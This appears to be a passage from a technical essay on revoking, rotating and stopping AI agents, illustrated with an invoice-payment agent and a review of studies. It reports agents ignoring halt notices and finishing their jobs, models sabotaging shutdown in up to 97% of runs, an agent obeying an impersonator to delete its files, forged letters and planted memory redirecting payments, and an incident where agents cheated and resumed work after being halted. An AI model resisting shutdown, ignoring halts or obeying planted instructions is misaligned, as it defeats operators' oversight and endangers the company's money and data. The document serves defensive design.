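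| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks in which it met every requirement |
|---|---|
| The most recent part of the transcript | 44.7% |
| A summary in prose | 42.8% |
| A structured record | 52.1% |
| The full history | 57.9% |
| The correct current state, supplied by the researchers | 85.3% |

Even with the full history, GPT-5.4 often failed to work out which facts were current. Supplying the current state directly helped far more than supplying more history. This supports giving P2 the bank's list of payments instead of P's transcript.

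The structured record raised the success rate of all six models compared with a recent transcript of the same length. But when the scoring also required the order status to match, five of the six models did worse with the structured record, although most of these differences could have been due to chance. A record with fixed fields can still omit a detail the next session needs.

In 19 of the order tasks, both the record and the transcript showed that an address update was complete. With the structured record, the models still repeated the update in 2 of 114 runs. Both repeats happened on the same task, so 2 in 114 isn't a reliable rate, but P2 needs a duplicate check outside the model even when its record is correct.

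KC and Budathoki's experiment is closer to planned rotation because the task stays the same and, in some runs, so does the model. They interrupted coding agents at 181 points across 75 tasks. A new agent then continued with either the changed files alone or the files and some account of the earlier work.

| What the new agent received besides the files | Reduction in median number of steps | Increase in tasks solved, in percentage points |
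|---|---|---|
| The full log | 57–59% | 6.1–14.9 |
| Notes in prose | 30–46% | 1.7–9.4 |
| Notes in fixed fields | 20–44% | 1.1–10.5 |

For two of the three models, the gains from either kind of notes were small enough to be due to chance. Notes therefore save work more reliably than they improve the result. The full log helped most, but it took up about 87,000 characters at the start, compared with 10,000 for the notes in fixed fields. A full log would also carry over to P2 any instructions that an attacker had slipped into the material P read.

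### When the instructions change

An operator may also change what a running agent should do, for example by lowering the largest payment P may make. *When Users Change Their Mind* tested this kind of change with six models from 2025 on 165 web tasks, such as shopping, finding a route or managing a code project. About 60% of the way through the task, the user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition.

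| Model | Success after one added requirement | Success after three changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 55% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 44% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 38% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | about 30% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | about 26% | 24% |
| Mistral Large 3 | about 23% | 14% |

The two columns come from runs with different starting instructions, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of extra interruptions. Most of the successful agents adapted within about ten actions. In one failure, the user changed the starting point of a journey, but the agent left the old one in the route form and reported a travel time for the wrong trip.

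The researchers judged the comparison runs by the final goal but never gave them the new instruction, so the study doesn't show how much better the agents would have done with the right instructions from the start. The researchers also never reset an agent or gave its work to another session, so the success rates apply only to changed instructions and can't predict how P2 would perform after a planned rotation. They do suggest that an operator who lowers P's payment limit should enforce the new limit at the gateway as well as telling P.

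Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, study changes of plan inside the server that runs the model. When a user changes the plan, an ordinary server cancels the old request and starts another. In 18 such cancellations, the server still delivered 170 tokens, or fragments of text, from the cancelled work. Their system, Retire, handles the change in five stages:

1. It withdraws the old version's permission to deliver output.
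2. It stops the old computation at the next safe point.
3. It finds the completed computation that the new version can still use.
4. It starts the new version.
5. It clears away the rest of the old version's resources.

Retire delivered no obsolete output in the tests. The new version's first token arrived after a median of 951 milliseconds instead of 1,127, and the median saving in paired runs was 17.1%. In a replay of two minutes of recorded interruptions to coding agents, with 24 changes of plan, all nine final versions made progress with Retire, compared with three of nine on the ordinary server.

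The saved computation covers only the opening text that both versions share, so it can't bring P's notes into P2 unless P2's instructions already contain them. Saving a fifth of a second matters little to an agent that pays an invoice every 30 seconds, but the order of the stages is useful for planned rotation too. The gateway should stop accepting payments from P before P2 makes its first one, even if P's old credential stays valid for a minute as a fallback. Otherwise both sessions might pay the same invoice.

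In this system, "authority" means only permission for text or saved computation to leave the old version. Zhang and colleagues leave outside actions to the agent's own software. Retire could discard P's unfinished request to pay an invoice, but it couldn't recall one that had reached the bank.

### Why a new session may not be clean

Many agents keep a memory that outlasts any one session. Suppose R reads the forged letter described earlier and saves a note that the supplier has changed its bank account, and the operator then replaces R and all its credentials. If the new session reads the same memory, it will match the supplier's next invoice to the thief's account.

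*Always-On Agents* warns that an instruction planted in memory can take effect long after the attacker is gone, when nothing in the current input looks suspicious. Even without an attacker, an old summary can override newer evidence, and an agent can gradually start treating a user's repeated preference for a fast checkout as permission to skip confirmation.

Deleting the bad entry may not be enough, because the agent may have drawn other conclusions from it. The survey cites a benchmark in which memory systems handled changes to dependent entries correctly in only 3% of cases. In another study it describes, a memory that kept an outdated conclusion but lost its source did more harm than an empty one, since the agent could no longer correct the conclusion. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any way to undo changes.

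Each memory entry should record its source, when it was written and which session wrote it. The company can then find every entry that R made after reading the forged letter, and every entry derived from those. P2 should take bank details from the approved supplier records and never treat a sentence in memory as an approval.

How much to carry over depends on why the operator is replacing the session. In a routine rotation, the new session can keep memory that has a known source. After a suspected compromise, it should start with only the memory entries that software copied from the bank and the company's other systems. The agent will lose some useful notes, such as a supplier's preferred invoice format, but it can relearn those more easily than the company can recover a stolen payment.

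### When a change calls for new approval

The head of accounts granted the mandate to an agent with a particular model, set of tools and memory. Rotation is a convenient time to upgrade any of these, so P2 may differ from P in more than its credential. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) examines when an existing grant should remain valid after such a change.

They propose fixing two things at the start. The grant lists the kinds of change it can survive, and it sets a ceiling on the effects the agent may have. A change that isn't on the list suspends the grant, even if the agent is asking for nothing new. Below the ceiling, the agent's permissions can shrink freely but can grow only when the agent meets stated conditions. At any time, its active permissions are

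*P* = *P*′ ∩ *B*,

where *P*′ is the set of permissions proposed for it, *B* is the ceiling and ∩ means "only what is in both". A record of 10,000 correct payments might justify using more of what the head of accounts has already allowed. It can't raise the ceiling, because the agent produced that evidence itself.

Zhang and Zhang divide the relevant changes into six overlapping classes. The invoice examples and responses below adapt their list.

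| Class of change | Example for the invoice mandate | Response |
|---|---|---|
| What controls the agent's decisions | P2 uses a new model | Test it, and continue only if the mandate allows this kind of upgrade |
| Tools and access | P2 can also edit supplier records | Remove the tool or ask for a new grant |
| Delegation | P2 assigns payments to a helper | Give the helper a narrower child mandate |
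| Stage of the work | P2 moves from preparing payments to sending them | Require a separate permission for sending |
| Trusted information | Text from a supplier's email enters lasting memory | Record its source and review it before large payments |
| Safeguards | Someone turns off the duplicate check | Stop payments until an authorised person restores it |

A session can become more dangerous when its work enters a new stage, even if the agent and its tools stay the same. For example, a session can do little harm while it prepares a list of payments, but much more once it starts sending them.

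Requiring an exact match with the original agent would be too strict, because every new session has different working state and the head of accounts would have to approve the mandate again every 48 minutes. Checking only the tool list would miss a new model or a poisoned memory. The paper is a formal analysis without measurements, so nobody yet knows how often its rules would suspend an agent unnecessarily.

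For the invoice mandate, the issuing service can compare P2 with P before giving P2 a credential. If P2 has the same model, tools and safeguards as P, and its memory comes from permitted sources, the mandate continues. If the company has switched to a new model and the mandate doesn't allow for that, the service withholds the credential until the head of accounts approves the change.

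## What revocation and rotation cannot do

Revocation and rotation control only what an agent may do next, and only in places the operator can reach. For example, the issuing service can withhold a credential from P2, but it can't recover money that P has already paid.

### Effects that have already happened

An operator can reverse some committed effects but can only compensate for others. Reversing restores the earlier state, as when staff recover a deleted supplier record from a backup. Compensating adds a second effect to offset the first, as when a supplier refunds a double payment. Even with a refund, the company goes without the money for a while, and the supplier could have refused to return it or gone bankrupt first.

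| What the agent did | Reverse or compensate | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved money at the bank | Reverse, by releasing the reservation | The money was unavailable in the meantime |
| Changed a supplier's bank account in the company's records | Reverse, from a backup | Any payments already sent to the wrong account |
| Posted a wrong ledger entry | Compensate, with a correcting entry | Both entries stay in the ledger |
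| Paid the wrong supplier | Compensate, by asking for a refund | Delay, and the risk of a refusal |
| Told a supplier that its money was on the way | Compensate, with a correction | The supplier may already have shipped goods |
| Sent the supplier file to an outsider | Neither | The outsider keeps the file |

In *The Law of Stop*, legal scholar Perez (2026) gives the example of an agent that sells its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations. Stopping the agent doesn't undo the sales, and unwinding them is slow, expensive and incomplete.

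Engineers often plan for compensation with a saga, a pattern that divides a long job into steps and gives each step a compensating action. Zhou and Zhang argue that sagas don't fully solve the problem for agents. Ordinary software retries the same request after a timeout, but an agent may change the amount, split the request in two or switch to another tool. The record of the first attempt then no longer matches the second, which makes it harder to work out what needs compensating. They also point out that no compensating action can undo a disclosure.

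Compensation also requires authority. Once the head of accounts has revoked the invoice mandate, P can't use it to request a refund, and restoring P's access for that purpose would be unwise. The operator should give the clean-up to a person, or to a new session whose mandate covers only refunds.

Copied data causes a similar problem. If R read the supplier file at 13:30, revoking its access at 14:00 prevents only further reads. The file may still be in R's working state, in a log, or with anyone R sent it to. The company can delete or restrict the copies it holds, but it can't recall the others. Rotation helps if the copied data is a credential, because changing a password makes the copy useless, but the company can't change a supplier's address or an employee's salary in this way.

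Because recovery is so limited, it is better to delay irreversible effects. Perez proposes a legally required delay between an agent's instruction and certain irreversible effects. For example, a bank might hold a transfer, or a storage service might keep a deleted file recoverable. Perez would limit the rule to actions harmful enough to justify the delay, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous. A company can adopt the same rule voluntarily, for instance by holding the first payment to any new bank account until the next morning, but this helps only if someone checks the payment before then.

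Perez also recommends keeping copies of essential records where the agent can't change them, and testing that staff can restore them. Without such a copy, a seemingly reversible change to the supplier records may be permanent.

### Six places to stop an agent

An operator may also lack control over the place where stopping an agent would work. Perez gives a non-exhaustive list of six places where someone could interrupt a running agent.

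| Site | What a stop there achieves | What can continue or go wrong | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model produces no new instructions | Other programs may still carry out earlier instructions | Model provider |
| Connections to tools and services | The agent loses access to a tool | The agent's program may retry, use another tool or find another route | The company using the agent |
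| The server running the agent's program | The program stops | The program can start again elsewhere | The company using the agent, or its cloud provider |
| The servers running the model | The model stops answering requests | The agent's program keeps running, with tool calls already sent | Model provider |
| The processors underneath | Nobody can use the withheld hardware | Export controls restrict who can acquire processors, but not how their owners use them | Chip maker or regulator |
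| The power supply | The equipment shuts down | Effects elsewhere remain, and the logs may be damaged | Electricity company or data centre |

The gateway in the invoice case belongs to the second site. It is a good place for the head of accounts to act because the company controls it and can stop P there without affecting other users of the same model. But the company has to cover every route to the bank, and the earlier problem of an unreachable gateway still applies. Stopping the model at its provider would stop new decisions across all routes at once, but the company can't order that by itself.

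The difficulty is greater for D, which runs on a supplier's platform. The company can refuse D's requests at its own email gateway, but only the platform can end D's program or empty its queue. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk must suspend its own use and notify the provider and the authorities, but, as Perez points out, this gives it no say in whether the system keeps running elsewhere. None of the 40 laws, standards and corporate policies that Perez surveyed provides for a stop at several sites at once.

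Voluntary cooperation can work, but it is fragile. Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008, infected machines that no single organisation controlled. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and domain name registries worked together to contain it. In a later review quoted by Perez, one participant said that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez therefore proposes an interruption plan, agreed before deployment, that binds every party whose help would be needed to stop an agent. For D, the company could specify in its contract whom to contact at the platform, how quickly the platform must act and what evidence it must return.

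Companies often have no way to stop a system. Perez used two language models to classify reports of harm from the public AI Incident Database. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that qualified, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible but was missing, there was usually no technical way to stop agents and physical systems, and usually no legal authority to act in cases such as deepfakes and fraud. At least half the incidents in the database date from 2024 or earlier, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to how often companies can stop agents like P today.

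### Kill switches that cut off the model

In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike (2026) introduced AI Kill Switch, a product for quickly controlling access to AI models. CrowdStrike describes this control as a foundation for coordinated containment of agents across its security platform.

Cutting off the model is useful because P can't choose another payment without it. It works even if the operator doesn't know which tools P can reach. But this control corresponds to the first and fourth of Perez's sites, so by itself it leaves several things running:

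- P's program can finish a payment that the model requested just before the cut.
- The payment service can still send the payments queued for 17:00.
- P's credentials still work for anyone who has copied them.
- If the developer has configured a second model as a backup, P's program may switch to it.

Cutting off a model can also stop too many agents. If L uses the same model, it can't continue the month-end closing, and every other agent behind the same switch stops too. An operator who doesn't yet know which agent is at fault may accept that for a few minutes. The operator should then revoke the affected mandate at the gateways and the payment service, so that the company can restore the model for the other agents.

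### Asking the model to stop

An operator could send the agent a message telling it to stop. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether models comply. Each agent had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, then write a summary. After its first or second command, the agent received a notice that the operation had been halted, with instructions to issue no more commands and report back. The notice appeared either at the end of a command's output or as a message in the conversation.

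A later test repeated the version with the notice in the command output, always after the second command, and added a Google model.

| Model | Where the notice appeared | Agents that mentioned it | Agents that stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o mini, later test | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
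| Gemini 2.5 Flash, later test | Command output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Putting the notice in the conversation made the OpenAI models acknowledge it, but they still finished the job. In the first test, they ran about two and a half more commands on average, roughly all the work that remained. Some mentioned the halt only after writing their summary.

Compliance also depended on when the message arrived. In a separate test, the server displayed a notice forbidding automated access before the agent had started work. GPT-4o mini withdrew in all 20 runs and Gemini in 11, whereas Gemini had complied more often in the halt test. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that obeys such a notice will also stop halfway through a job.

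These are mostly older models, and the task was harmless, so newer models might respond differently to a halt during a series of payments. The variation is still a problem for an operator who relies on compliance, because if the company upgrades the model when it rotates P, the new session may react differently to the same message.

### Enforcement outside the model

Munirathinam then compared asking a model to halt with enforcing the halt. In the enforced version, the harness scanned each tool result for the halt notice and, if it found one, ended the loop before the model could request anything else. The test used a simulated task and six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4.1.

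| Method | Runs that stopped | Actions after the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 28 of 120 | 195 |
| Ending the loop in the harness | 120 of 120 | 0 |

Gemini accounted for 20 of the 28 runs that stopped when asked. The perfect score for enforcement is unsurprising, since the program was designed to end the loop every time. The test mainly confirms that the program worked with six different models and didn't stop any of the 60 runs that received no halt notice. Enforcement only ends the process, so the operator has to deal with credentials and queued work separately.

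A more strongly worded instruction may not help. Perez describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, with more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task. They did so in up to 97% of runs, even when told to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, which normally takes priority over a user's messages, made most models more likely to resist. These scenarios were artificial. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16%, which would still be too high for a control that protects a bank account.

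Models that obey too readily are also a danger. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. If P stopped for anyone who sent a convincing message, a supplier's competitor could halt payments by hiding a stop notice in an invoice. A program outside the model should therefore check who sent a stop command and whether that person has the authority to give it.

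A halt message can still be useful once the gateway is refusing P's requests. It gives P a chance to save its notes and explain what it was doing, and the company loses little if P ignores it. If P may be hijacked, the operator should treat those notes as unreliable.

### What starts the next session

Revoking all current sessions doesn't remove the reason they existed. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI described earlier, halting the runs did not end the activity, because newly started agents resumed it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had also revoked the agents' credentials and tightened access controls before restarting the evaluations.

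New credentials could not change the conditions that had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI reports that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Training had also rewarded some kinds of cheating. After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the main model involved (the files that contain what it learned in training) and delayed some training runs. Those measures addressed the source of new agents as well as the agents already running.

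In the invoice case, suppose the head of accounts replaces R after R has read the forged letter. If the letter is still in the inbox, the new R can read it and match the same invoices to the thief's account, even if no memory survives the rotation. The operator has to remove the letter, correct the supplier record and find out how the letter got through. If R's written instructions tell it to accept changes of bank account by email, the operator has to change them too.

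When a company stops using an agent altogether, it should also remove the agent's identity. South distinguishes this "de-provisioning" from revocation. After its access ends, the agent may still be registered with the company's login service, and other organisations may still trust it. Anyone who gained control of that identity could try to use it. The company should delete the registration, tell other organisations to remove the agent from their access lists, and transfer or close any files and accounts the agent owned.

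### How much can happen before anyone reacts

P makes two payments a minute, even when no one is monitoring it. The table shows how many payments it could make before someone stops it, assuming an average payment of €1,000 and no other limit.

| Time until the payments stop | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1 | €1,000 |
| 5 minutes | 10 | €10,000 |
| 1 hour | 120 | €120,000 |
| Overnight, 17:00 to 9:00 | 1,920 | €1,920,000 |
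| 11 days | 31,680 | €31,680,000 |

The new agents had resumed the activity by 8 July, but OpenAI did not begin stopping the runs until eleven days later, on 19 July, after a security alert that day. One of its teams had noticed some of the earlier activity in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Making revocation take effect in 5 seconds instead of 30 would have made almost no difference to that delay.

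The operator may also miss something when revoking, such as a session that isn't in the register or a token that R narrowed offline and passed on. The company therefore needs limits that work even if nobody notices a problem and the register is incomplete.

### Caps on spending and actions

If the payment service enforces limits on amounts and numbers of payments, the most P can lose is

min(*B*, *n* × *m*, *r* × *T* × *m*),

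where *B* is the money left under the spending cap, *n* is the number of payments left, *m* is the largest payment allowed, *r* is the highest permitted rate and *T* is the time until the payments stop. "Min" means the smallest of the three. Only the last term depends on time, so the other two still limit the loss if the operator reacts late.

Suppose the mandate has €400,000 left, P may make ten more payments, and no payment may exceed €5,000 without approval. If P makes two payments a minute and nothing else limits the total, it could spend €600,000 during an hour's delay. The spending cap lowers this to €400,000, and the limit on the number of payments lowers it to €50,000. Even if the operator took until the next morning to act, the loss would be at most €50,000.

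This holds only if P doesn't get a new allowance in the meantime. South also recommends the action-limited tokens described earlier, which protect the company against slow revocation. But the issuing service keeps replacing these tokens until the operator revokes the mandate, so P keeps getting new ones as long as nobody notices the problem.

A spending cap on the whole mandate covers both, but the possible loss depends on when the cap resets. Suppose the cap is €1,000,000 a day, resetting at midnight, and P has properly paid €600,000 since 9:00 when a thief takes control at 17:00. The thief can steal €400,000 before midnight and another €1,000,000 before staff arrive at 9:00. If the cap instead applies to any 24-hour period, P's €600,000 still counts against it overnight, and the thief can steal only €400,000 before staff arrive.

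All sessions under the mandate must share a single limit. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that has permission to buy one item and asks two other agents to buy it, each with a limit of one. Both obey their limits, and together they buy two. A shared limit can also fail if checking it and using it are separate steps. If €5,000 remains, two payment sessions could both see that amount and spend it. The payment service should therefore check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible step.

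A cap at the payment service also applies to unregistered sessions if their payments go through that service. To limit losses through a forgotten direct connection to the bank, the company can pay suppliers from a separate account with no overdraft and transfer in only what it expects to need each day. The most it can lose through that connection is then the account's balance, even if all the company's own software fails.

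Tight limits can delay legitimate payments. At the end of the month, legitimate invoices may reach the cap, and suppliers will wait until somebody raises it. The head of accounts can reduce these delays by setting each day's cap to the total of the approved invoices due that day, plus a small margin. Software shouldn't raise the cap automatically when P requests it, because a hijacked session would send the same request.

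Caps are much less effective against disclosure. A limit of ten emails an hour would still let D send the entire supplier file in the first one. Before a session starts, the operator has to limit what data it can read. D needs the contact details of suppliers with missing delivery notes, so its credential should give it access only to those details.
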